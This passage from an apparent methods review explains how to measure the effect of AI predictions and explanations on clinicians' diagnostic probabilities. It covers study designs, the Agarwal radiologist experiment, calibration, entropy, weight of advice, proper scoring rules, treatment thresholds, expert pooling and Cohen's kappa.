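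The order of the conditions can also distort results. Clinicians get faster with practice and worse with fatigue, so if they always read with AI last, these effects get mixed up with the AI's. Researchers usually randomise the order. They can't do that within a single case, because a clinician can't forget an explanation she has just seen, but they can have her return to the case after a wash-out period, a break long enough for her to forget it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study with at least a month between sessions.

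Agarwal and colleagues used three designs so that the weaknesses of one would not decide the result:

| Design | Radiologists | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | Different patients with and without AI | No before-and-after score for the same patient |
| 2 | 33 | Same patients with and without AI, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists might remember a case |
| 3 | 35 | Same patients, first without AI and then with it | AI comes with a second look |

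The researchers also checked whether the wash-out period had worked. In the second design, radiologists moved towards an AI prediction when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. Practice made them faster but not more accurate.

A wash-out period makes it harder to tell whether the AI changed a clinician's estimate. If a radiologist says 40% today and 50% in two weeks, the difference may come from the AI or from ordinary variation in how she reads the scan. Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for this variation when they estimated how people combine AI predictions with their own judgement. A study with only a few readers would have much less data for this correction.

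### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is one of the most careful uses of elicited probabilities in medicine, but it tested AI predictions rather than explanations. The radiologists saw the AI's probability for each finding, with no heat map or other explanation of how the AI had reached it.

The 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. In a two-by-two design, the researchers varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's predictions and whether she saw the patient's clinical history, such as laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray.

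The radiologists gave a probability on the slider for each possible finding. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. In the first and third designs, a random subset of the radiologists could win a $120 gift card. The reward followed a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. The incentive made no significant difference to accuracy.

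Five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai with at least ten years' experience provided the reference standard (the answers counted as correct). A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" here means agreement with this panel, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.

Judged against the panel, the AI was better than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the finding about 85% of the time. The AI's rank among the radiologists depends on the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues took the other participants' average as the standard instead, using readings made with the clinical history, the AI was better than only 43% of the radiologists.

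Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but it did not improve the radiologists' accuracy. With only the X-ray, their probabilities differed from the reference standard by 22.6 points on average. Adding the AI's predictions increased this error by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so an average improvement of more than about half a point is unlikely. The clinical history reduced the error by 0.9 points, or 4%.

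The predictions had helpful and harmful effects that cancelled out in the average. They helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. They also helped when the radiologist was unsure, but did harm when the radiologist was already confident that a finding was absent.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of information:

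log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would count only what the AI adds to her own reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own judgement. Suppose a radiologist starts at 30%, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. If the output doesn't overlap with what she already knows, her estimate should rise to 63%. With the estimated weights, it rises to only about 40%.

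Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves their estimate in the right direction but not far enough still does better than one who doesn't move it at all. The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

For example, an AI prediction of 30% can be evidence against disease, even though the two main findings were present in only about 15% of cases. If a radiologist has already noticed a suspicious patch and the disease is present, the AI will usually give a number higher than 30%, so a prediction of 30% should lower her estimate slightly. If she treats the prediction as separate from what she has already seen, she raises her estimate instead. On average, the radiologists showed this pattern when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, raising their probabilities when an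 ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

In 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction seemed to point one way on its own but pointed the other way once the researchers accounted for what the radiologist already knew. Seeing the prediction increased the average error in these readings by 4.2 points. In another 25.1%, where the theory implied that AI should help, seeing the prediction reduced the error by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory gave no clear answer, the error rose by 3.2 points. Across all readings, seeing the prediction had almost no effect on the average error.

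The null average effect is better supported than this account of its cause. Before the second design in *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2022) began, the team registered the error in radiologists' probabilities as a primary outcome, but did not register the method for estimating and comparing the weights.

An explanation could plausibly reduce the second error. A heat map over the patch the radiologist had already noticed would show her that the AI was probably relying on the same evidence. But if she took the heat map as independent confirmation, it could make the error worse. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen.

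### How well clinicians estimate probabilities without AI

A before-and-after score starts from the clinician's own estimate, and that estimate is often far off. Morgan and colleagues described four patients to their 553 practitioners, about half of whom were doctors in training, and asked how likely a disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. This table gives the median answers, with the range supported by published research in brackets:

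| Disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Cardiac ischemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

Every median was too high. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia.

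Another question included all the numbers respondents needed to calculate the probability of disease after a positive test. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test catches every case but also gives a false positive in 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, there would be one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the probability is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

Morgan and colleagues also separated bad starting estimates from bad updating. Dividing the odds after a test by the odds before it shows how strong the practitioner considered the evidence. For pneumonia, going from 80% to 95% raises the odds from 4 to 19, a ratio of 4.75, while research supports a ratio of about 2.6. For a positive exercise stress test, the median ratio was 21, while research supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a positive urine culture, the median ratio was 9, which matches the research, so the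 practitioners' main mistake there was their starting estimate. With a ratio of 9, a doctor who starts at 1% should end up at about 8%, while one who starts at 20% ends up at 69%.

Later studies found similar errors. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family physicians gave a median probability of 10% for breast cancer before testing, when the evidence supported 0.2%, and 5% for colorectal cancer, when it supported 0.06%. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* compared clinicians' estimates with those of a clinical prediction rule and found that 56% were too high, 21% were too low and 23% fell within the accepted range. The underestimates were mostly for patients who probably had influenza.

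These studies used written cases and compared the answers with published research or a formula, not with real patients' outcomes. Doctors may make better decisions in practice than their percentages suggest, and participants told Morgan and colleagues that they often don't think in probabilities. This is a problem for measuring the effect of an explanation, because the probability a doctor writes down may not be the belief that guides the doctor's decision.

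### What poor calibration does to a before-and-after score

Poor calibration at the start can reverse the sign of an uncertainty reduction score. In the pneumonia scenario, the practitioners judged the strength of a negative X-ray about right, at a median ratio of 0.3. A negative X-ray should take a well-calibrated doctor from a 35% probability of pneumonia to about 15%, making her more certain. A doctor who starts at 80% and gives the X-ray the same weight ends up at about 57%. She has moved more points towards the truth than her colleague, but her uncertainty has risen because she is now close to 50%. Similarly, an AI explanation that gave both doctors equally good evidence against pneumonia would appear to reduce uncertainty only for the first.

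If clinicians are miscalibrated, randomising them to separate groups leaves the groups similarly miscalibrated on average. The difference between the groups still reflects the effect of the explanation on their answers, but a fall in uncertainty may not be an improvement, and the result might not carry over to clinicians who start from better estimates.

Calibration may also affect how much clinicians gain from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and accuracy without AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps improved more with AI, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation of better calibration. The link is fairly weak, and it was no longer statistically significant when Martin used a more detailed measure of calibration,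 which compares confidence with accuracy in ten separate bands.

Researchers can try to correct for poor calibration by replacing each stated probability with the frequency it corresponds to. If findings that a radiologist rates at 80% are present only half the time, her 80% becomes 50%. Agarwal and colleagues did this, and the broad pattern of when AI helped and when it harmed stayed the same. However, one of the two updating errors, the radiologists' apparent preference for their own judgement, looked much smaller. Correcting their unaided estimates raised the weight on the AI from 0.26 to 0.60 and lowered the weight on their own judgement from 0.88 to 0.64, so the two were nearly equal. Much of the apparent preference may therefore have come from how the radiologists used the probability scale. The model in which they overlooked the overlap between the AI's reading and their own still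 fitted best.

This correction needs many cases with a reference standard for each clinician. Even in this experiment, some radiologists had no positive cases of a particular finding, so the individual correction set all their probabilities for that finding to zero. The blood-cell study, with five experts looking at nine images, would provide far too little data to correct each expert's probabilities individually.

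## Turning the answers into a score

Researchers need a formula to turn a clinician's answers before and after an explanation into one number. Several exist, and two formulas can give opposite results for the same pair of answers.

Suppose a doctor puts the chance that a patient has pneumonia at 40%. An AI system then puts it at 90% and shows a heat map, and she raises her estimate to 85%. She is now more certain, but her new estimate is more accurate only if the patient has pneumonia.

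### Scores that need no reference standard

The simplest score is the second confidence rating minus the first, but it doesn't record which diagnosis the doctor favours. A rise from 3 to 6 gives a score of 3 whether she has become surer that the patient has pneumonia or surer that he doesn't.

For elicited probabilities, the usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a yes-or-no diagnosis has probability p, its entropy is

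H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50%, as with a coin toss, and zero at 0% or 100%. The doctor's entropy falls from 0.97 bits at 40% to 0.61 bits at 85%, so her uncertainty reduction score is 0.36 bits. The formula uses only her probabilities, so the score is the same whether or not the patient has pneumonia.

When there are more than two possible diagnoses, researchers add up −p log₂ p over all of them. *EvoClinician* (2026), which describes an AI system for diagnosing patients over several steps, defines the information gained from a step as the fall in this sum.

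The sum doesn't depend on how similar the diagnoses are. A doctor split evenly between two kinds of pneumonia has 1 bit of uncertainty, and so does one split evenly between pneumonia and a heart attack. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts for this in an AI agent that asks patients follow-up questions, so that closely related diseases add less uncertainty than unrelated ones.

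Entropy also leaves out how dangerous each disease is. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction*, give the example of a question whose answer lowers entropy by making acid reflux look more likely, but doesn't settle whether the patient has a serious heart condition. When they chose an AI agent's questions by clinical risk instead of entropy, its clinical loss fell by 21.5%. This loss combines wrong diagnoses with overlooked alternatives, and gives more weight to severe diseases. Some of this gain is expected, because they designed the agent to minimise that same loss.

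How much entropy falls depends heavily on the starting point. Moving from 50% to 55% lowers entropy by 0.007 bits, while moving from 90% to 95% lowers it by 0.18 bits, about 25 times as much. An explanation can therefore score much higher with clinicians who are already nearly certain than with undecided ones, even if it moves both groups by 5 percentage points.

If the clinician is estimating a quantity, such as how long a patient will stay in hospital, researchers can subtract the width of her second interval from the width of her first. An 80% interval that goes from 4–10 days to 5–7 days has narrowed by 4 days. This calculation doesn't use the patient's actual length of stay, so a clinician can get a high score simply by being overconfident.

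### Weight of advice

Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moves towards the AI. If her initial estimate is I, the AI's advice is A and her final estimate is F,

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

The doctor in the pneumonia example has a weight of advice of (85 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.9, so she moved nine-tenths of the way to the AI's figure. A score of 0 means she did not move, and 1 means she adopted the AI's figure. The formula requires the AI's output to be on the same scale as her answers. It does not use the outcome, so her score is 0.9 even if the patient turns out not to have pneumonia.

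Weight of advice can differ for identical advice, depending on where clinicians think it came from. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care clinicians how likely patients with advanced cancer were to survive the next two weeks. Everyone received the same advice from a prognostic algorithm, but the researchers told half of them that it came from another clinician. The average weight of advice was 0.44 among those who thought it came from an algorithm and 0.31 among the others, yet their average final estimates were almost identical, at 69.19% and 69.20%. Because the score is a ratio, a move of 2 points out of a possible 4 counts as much as a move of 20 out of 40.

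If a clinician's first estimate matches the AI's, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (2023), Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues asked 32 physicians to estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients, and had to exclude 72 answers for this reason. An explanation might well have made the physicians surer in those cases, but weight of advice can't measure that. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that the score is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. For example, a doctor who starts at 40%, sees advice of 42% and answers 45% gets a score of 2.5.

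Researchers often replace scores below 0 with 0 and scores above 1 with 1. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, warn that this may hide the true size of the AI's influence. Replacing these scores can also hide good reasoning. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before any examination. A doctor's examination then suggests 60%, and an AI system using completely separate evidence suggests 70%. Both findings point towards disease, so together they justify about 78%, which is higher than either. A doctor who worked this out would have a weight of advice of 1.8, which researchers would cut to 1.

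Absolute values cause a different problem. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, ignored the signs of both differences in the formula, so a doctor who moves from 40% to 20% after advice of 100% scores 0.33, as if she had moved a third of the way towards the AI.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and later with AI advice. Instead of dividing, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much the experts' first estimates and the advice each influenced their final answers. The advice had nearly as much influence as the first estimates.

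A typical weight of advice may describe few of the individual answers. In the experiment by Laxar and colleagues, the median was 0.33, but the physicians kept their original answer in 30% of cases, and the median in the other cases was 0.5. They tended either to ignore the advice or to move about halfway towards it.

Weight of advice can also differ from what clinicians report about themselves. The median in that experiment was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one, not a significant difference. But when the researchers asked months later, the physicians remembered trusting the system more with explanations (7 out of 10) than without them (4 out of 10). The explanation was a graphic with randomly generated values and some fictional factors.

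Panigutti and colleagues found the opposite pattern among 28 healthcare providers, mostly nurses, who estimated patients' risk of a heart attack. The median weight of advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, but the explanation did not significantly affect how much their confidence changed. If the researchers had recorded only confidence, they would have found no significant effect. The AI was right about every patient in this experiment, so moving towards its advice always made an estimate more accurate.

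### Scores that use the outcome

To find out whether a clinician's estimate has become more accurate, researchers have to compare it with the reference standard. With o = 1 if the disease is present and o = 0 if it is absent,

Brier score = (p − o)²

The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability that the clinician gave to whatever turned out to be true. Lower is better for both scores as written here, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the literature also contains versions in which higher is better. The pneumonia example gives these results:

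| Measure | Pneumonia present | Pneumonia absent |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 0.97 → 0.61 | 0.97 → 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.36 → 0.02 | 0.16 → 0.72 |
| Logarithmic score (bits) | 1.32 → 0.23 | 0.74 → 2.74 |

If the patient has no pneumonia, the doctor has made a serious error, but entropy falls by the same amount as if she had been right.

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, so an honest answer gets the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. A doctor who believes 40% and reports 40% has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. If she reports 0% instead, her expected score worsens to 0.40.

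The plain distance between the probability and the outcome is not a proper score. For the same doctor, the expected distance is 0.48 if she honestly reports 40% and 0.40 if she reports 0%, so she does better by pretending to be certain. Agarwal and colleagues based their radiologists' bonuses on squared error, as in the Brier score, but used the plain distance as a main measure of accuracy. Anything that pushed the radiologists' answers towards 0% or 100% could have improved that measure without giving them new information. However, when the researchers counted incorrect follow-up decisions instead, the AI's predictions helped and harmed in much the same circumstances, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain their findings.

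The two proper scores differ most on confident mistakes. A doctor who gives 0% to a disease that the patient has gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, but her logarithmic score is infinite. One such answer can make the average logarithmic score for the whole study infinite unless the researchers cap the score.

Intervals have a scoring rule too. Gneiting treats an interval as a pair of percentiles, so an 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th. The score is the interval's width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside the interval. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. In the hospital-stay example, if the patient stays 6 days, the score improves from 6 to 2. If the patient stays 9 days, it worsens from 6 to 2 + 10 × 2 = 22.

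Accuracy scores need many patients as well as a reference standard. Even if a doctor is perfectly calibrated, about 15 of every 100 patients to whom she gives an 85% chance of having the disease will not have it, and she will score poorly on each of them.

### When greater uncertainty is an improvement

A second patient has a blood clot in the lung. His doctor puts the chance of a clot at 5%, then raises it to 40% after seeing the AI's output. The doctor was confidently wrong and is now unsure, so entropy rises from 0.29 to 0.97 bits and the uncertainty reduction score is negative. But the new estimate is much closer to the truth, so the Brier score improves from 0.90 to 0.36 and the logarithmic score from 4.32 to 1.32.

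Such rises occur even when a doctor uses new information perfectly. For example, if 1,000 patients each have a 5% chance of a clot, about 50 of them will have one. New information then divides them into 100 patients with a 40% risk (40 clots) and 900 with a risk of about 1.1% (10 clots). Entropy rises from 0.29 bits to 0.97 for the 100 patients and falls to 0.09 for the 900, so the average across all 1,000 falls to 0.18 bits.

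Correct updating never raises entropy on average. The revised probabilities have to average out to the original one, and the graph of entropy is an arch, so points on either side of the original are lower on average than the original itself. Wong and colleagues choose their agent's questions by calculating, for each one, the expected fall in entropy over all the answers the patient might give. A single answer can still raise entropy, so a study that includes mostly surprising cases, such as sick patients whom doctors had thought healthy, could find that entropy rose even if every clinician updated correctly.

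Entropy is a good guide to accuracy only if clinicians are well calibrated. If a doctor gives each of 100 patients an 85% chance of having a disease and 85 of them have it, she is well calibrated, and her average logarithmic score is 0.61 bits, the same as her entropy. If only 40 have it, her average score is 1.74 bits, but her entropy is still 0.61. The practitioners' estimates in the study by Morgan and colleagues were far off, so researchers can't assume that clinicians are well calibrated.

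Engineers who design AI systems to choose diagnostic tests face the same problem. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) explains that choosing tests by entropy can favour one that leaves a confident but wrong belief near 10% over one that challenges it. Tests chosen by a different measure, KL divergence, gave better results. If p₁ is the old probability and p₂ the new one, the divergence is usually

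p₂ log₂ (p₂ / p₁) + (1 − p₂) log₂ ((1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁))

The KL divergence is 0.80 bits for the patient with the clot and 0.62 bits for the pneumonia example. It is never negative, so a doctor gets credit for abandoning a confident belief, and just as much credit if that belief was correct.

### The treatment threshold

A clinician's estimate can become more accurate without changing what happens to the patient. Whether it changes the decision depends on the treatment threshold, which the earlier rule expressed as odds. To get it as a probability, let f be the cost of treating a healthy patient and m the cost of missing a sick one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Treatment then has an expected cost of (1 − p)f and no treatment an expected cost of pm, so treatment is the better choice when

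p > f / (f + m)

If missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

With this threshold, the doctor who moved from 40% to 85% would have treated the patient for pneumonia anyway, so the fall in entropy did not change the decision. The doctor who moved from 5% to 40% crossed the threshold and treated a patient who would otherwise have gone untreated, which may have saved the patient's life even though entropy rose.

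Correct decisions usually have costs as well. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives example costs of 15 for a disease that doctors detect and treat, 95 for one they miss, 5 for an unnecessary intervention and 0 for leaving a healthy person alone. A missed disease therefore costs 80 more than a treated one, and the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

Doctors can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) therefore derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. If the thresholds were 10% and 70%, a rise from 40% to 85% would change the decision from testing to treating immediately. So researchers need to know which options the clinicians would have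 had in practice.

The Brier score is proportional to the average harm from the clinician's decisions across all thresholds from 0% to 100%, if the harms of the two errors always add up to the same total. When the patient has pneumonia, the score improves by 0.34 because the clinician's decision would have changed for the better at any threshold between 40% and 85%. A clinician whose threshold is 20% would have made the same decision anyway, so they get no benefit.

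Guo and colleagues show how to build a proper scoring rule around the decision being made. Researchers work out which action a stated probability implies, then score that action against the patient's true condition. When people disagree about how harmful each error is, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with many scoring rules and looking at the worst case.

### Measuring the explanation's share

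Unless a score starts from the estimate given after the prediction alone, as the three-stage design allows, it credits the explanation with the prediction's effect too. If the doctor in the pneumonia example went from 40% to 80% after the prediction and to 85% after the heat map, the scores divide as follows:

| Score | Effect of the prediction | Effect of the heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | 0.25 bits | 0.11 bits |
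| Brier improvement, pneumonia present | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Brier improvement, pneumonia absent | −0.48 | −0.08 |
| Rise in weight of advice | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The heat map accounts for only 5 of the 45 percentage points but nearly a third of the fall in entropy, because the doctor was already fairly sure when it appeared.

Guo and colleagues define the behavioural value of an explanation as people's average performance with the prediction and explanation, minus their average performance with the prediction alone. But this difference may not come from the explanation's content. In an experiment they reanalysed, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heat maps that highlighted random words improved it by 7.

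A small effect may mean that the prediction had already removed most of the uncertainty the explanation could have reduced. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that adding explanations to the AI's suggestions did not significantly increase adherence to them. One possible reason is that the suggestions alone had already persuaded most participants as much as anything could.

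It therefore helps to know how much improvement was possible. For the biopsy decision, Guo and colleagues estimated from hospital records that making the best use of each patient's data would raise the average score by about 0.12 over making the same decision for every patient. An explanation that raised clinicians' average score by 0.06 would achieve about half of that improvement.

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure what a piece of information could add to people's existing decisions. They train one model to predict the outcome from those decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the information. They then compare the results of acting on each model's predictions. If the results are about the same, either the information is irrelevant or people are already using it.

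### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score | What it needs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clinician feel surer? | Change in confidence | Two ratings | Which diagnosis she favours and whether it is right |
| Do her probabilities show less uncertainty? | Fall in entropy | Probabilities for every diagnosis | Whether she is right and how serious each disease is |
| Is her estimate of a quantity more precise? | Narrowing of the interval | Two intervals | Whether the interval contains the true value |
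| Did she move towards the AI? | Weight of advice | Her two estimates and the AI's, on the same scale | Whether the AI is right |
| Are her probabilities more accurate? | Improvement in the Brier or logarithmic score | Probabilities and a reference standard | Whether any decision changes |
| Does she make better decisions? | Fall in the cost of her decisions | A reference standard, her options and the costs of errors | Changes of mind that don't affect the decision |

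Entropy is the natural choice for a study of uncertainty, but researchers should report it with the Brier or logarithmic score, because entropy can fall when clinicians become overconfident as well as when they learn.

An accuracy score can be no more reliable than its reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues applied a 50% cut-off to their expert panel's average, so an average of 51% counts as the finding being present. A radiologist who also says 51% then gets a Brier score of 0.24, while one who says 99% gets a nearly perfect score. The researchers found similar results when they used the panel's average as the standard instead of the cut-off, and when they kept only the cases on which the panel was clear.

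## Combining experts: agreement, consensus and sample size

Most studies put the same cases to several clinicians, so the researchers must combine the answers. They can average the clinicians' separate answers, or have the clinicians discuss each case and agree on one answer. The consensus scores in a rectal cancer study, described in a later section, are an example of the second method.

Suppose three radiologists rate how well a heat map fits a tumour, from 1 to 5. If they separately answer 1, 3 and 5, the average is 3 and the spread shows how much they disagree. If they discuss it and agree on 3, readers can't tell from that number whether they disagreed at first. The 3 might also be the most senior radiologist's view. *Expert opinion in decision-making*, a review of ways to consult experts, lists dominant voices, groupthink and deference to seniority as known risks of panels that meet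 in person.

Discussion does less harm if the clinicians record their own answers first. In *Are two readers more reliable than one?*, two readers scored neck ligaments on MRI scans separately and then settled their differences. Their combined reading was more reproducible than the expert's alone. The paper advises researchers to collect separate readings before any consensus reading, because otherwise nobody can tell how much the readers differed. Brankovic and colleagues recommend counting answers, which also requires separate ratings.

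Even when clinicians answer separately, researchers should calculate an uncertainty score for each clinician and then average the scores. Averaging the clinicians' probabilities first can mislead. If one doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 10% and another puts it at 90%, each answer has an entropy of 0.47 bits, but their average of 50% has an entropy of 1 bit. If an explanation then persuades the first doctor to say 90% as well, the entropy of the average falls by 0.53 bits, although neither doctor is any surer than before.

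### Structured elicitation

Engineers and risk analysts, who often need expert judgements where data are scarce, have developed formal procedures for collecting them, called structured expert elicitation. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can revise their own over several rounds. *Conceptual framework for task shifting and task sharing*, which reports a Delphi study, explains that this reduces the social pressure of a face-to-face meeting. However, the process doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) ran a simulated experiment with this kind of feedback and found no evidence that people who revised their estimates differed in accuracy from those who didn't.

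In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), each expert first gives a private probability distribution, and the group then discusses the reasons for any differences and agrees on a single distribution. According to *Dietary reference values for sodium*, the experts agree on what an impartial expert could reasonably believe after hearing all their judgements and reasons, and they don't have to persuade one another. The resulting distribution may be a sensible basis for a policy, but it might not match what any of the experts believes, so it can't show how uncertain they are.

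Roger Cooke's Classical Model combines experts' estimates without discussion and gives more weight to experts who perform well on test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the method. Experts answer "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't, usually giving a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above her 95th percentile. Her calibration score is the p-value from a test of whether her results fit this pattern. Her weight is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow her distributions are, or zero if the score is below a chosen cut-off.

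The weights can be extremely unequal. With 20 seed questions, the ideal pattern is 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of about 0.62. An overconfident expert with 5, 5, 5 and 5 gets about 0.0001, so her opinion will have almost no weight however narrow her distributions are.

The best-known evidence for the method is that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison judged the results with the same seed questions and formula that had set the weights, which favoured Cooke's method. The weights also need a lot of data. According to research cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), ten seed questions are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and detecting a difference of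 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

Seed questions are often related, which makes them less informative about an expert's calibration. If several of them concern the same indicator in different regions, one unusual year can make a well-calibrated expert look bad on all of them. Calleo estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

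For health technology assessment, Bojke and colleagues recommend collecting individual judgements from at least five experts and pooling them with equal weights. They doubt that performance scores would be practical in this field, and warn that a push for consensus can erase real differences, such as those between doctors who treat different kinds of patients. Researchers who study explanations could use old cases with biopsy results as seed questions, but few clinicians would have time to answer enough of them.

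These procedures are designed to produce a good estimate, not to measure change. If clinicians discuss a case after giving their first probability and before giving their second, the change reflects their colleagues' influence as well as the explanation's. Researchers who want a discussion should hold it after collecting both answers.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Researchers who pool probabilities usually take the plain average, called the linear pool. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool. To calculate it for a yes-or-no diagnosis, they convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), average those, and convert the result back. The two methods can differ greatly. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example with probabilities of 0.1% and 50%:

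| Method | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | (0.1% + 50%) / 2 | 25% |
| Average of log-odds | odds of 1/999 and 1, geometric mean 0.032 | 3% |

With the 20% treatment threshold from the previous section, the plain average implies treating the patient and the average of log-odds implies not treating him.

The gap arises because the logarithmic pool gives much more weight to a confident "almost certainly not". *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets this pool as averaging the experts' evidence. A doctor who says 0.1% is claiming very strong evidence against the disease, while one who says 50% has no evidence either way. The extra weight makes sense if the first doctor has seen a decisive test result, but her answer will dominate even if she was careless with the slider.

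The logarithmic pool is also sensitive to how researchers treat extreme answers. If they limit every probability to between 5% and 95% before calculating odds, as Agarwal and colleagues did, the doctor's 0.1% becomes 5% and the pooled probability rises from 3% to 19%. Without a limit, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other clinicians say.

With three or more diagnoses, the logarithmic pool can also make the leading outcome as likely as the more confident expert thought, whereas the plain average falls between the two experts' estimates. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one expert gives three outcomes 60%, 36% and 4%, and the other gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. The plain averages are 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%, while the logarithmic pool gives 75%, 15% and 10%. This happens because each expert considers a different alternative unlikely,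 and a low probability from either expert reduces the logarithmic pool more than it reduces the average.

On a yes-or-no question, neither average can be more extreme than the most extreme expert's probability, though sometimes the combined estimate should be. In the earlier example, a doctor and an AI system had separate evidence, which together justified a higher probability than either gave. Two doctors who read the same X-ray in the same way have no separate evidence to combine. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites proofs that the plain average is typically not extreme enough and discusses ways to push it towards 0% or 100%, but shows that the opposite adjustment is sometimes better. In a study of explanations, all the clinicians usually see the same scan and the same AI output, so there is little reason to make their average more extreme.

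### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how closely different experts judging the same cases give the same answers. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but two people who answered at random would also agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Suppose two clinicians judge whether each of 100 AI explanations is medically reasonable:

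| | B: reasonable | B: unreasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reasonable | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| A: unreasonable | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 90 explanations. But each calls 94% of them reasonable, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 88.72%. Kappa is therefore

(0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11.

If the clinicians had agreed that 45 explanations were reasonable and 45 were unreasonable, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. If they had agreed that 90 were reasonable and none were unreasonable, kappa would have been slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives similar examples.

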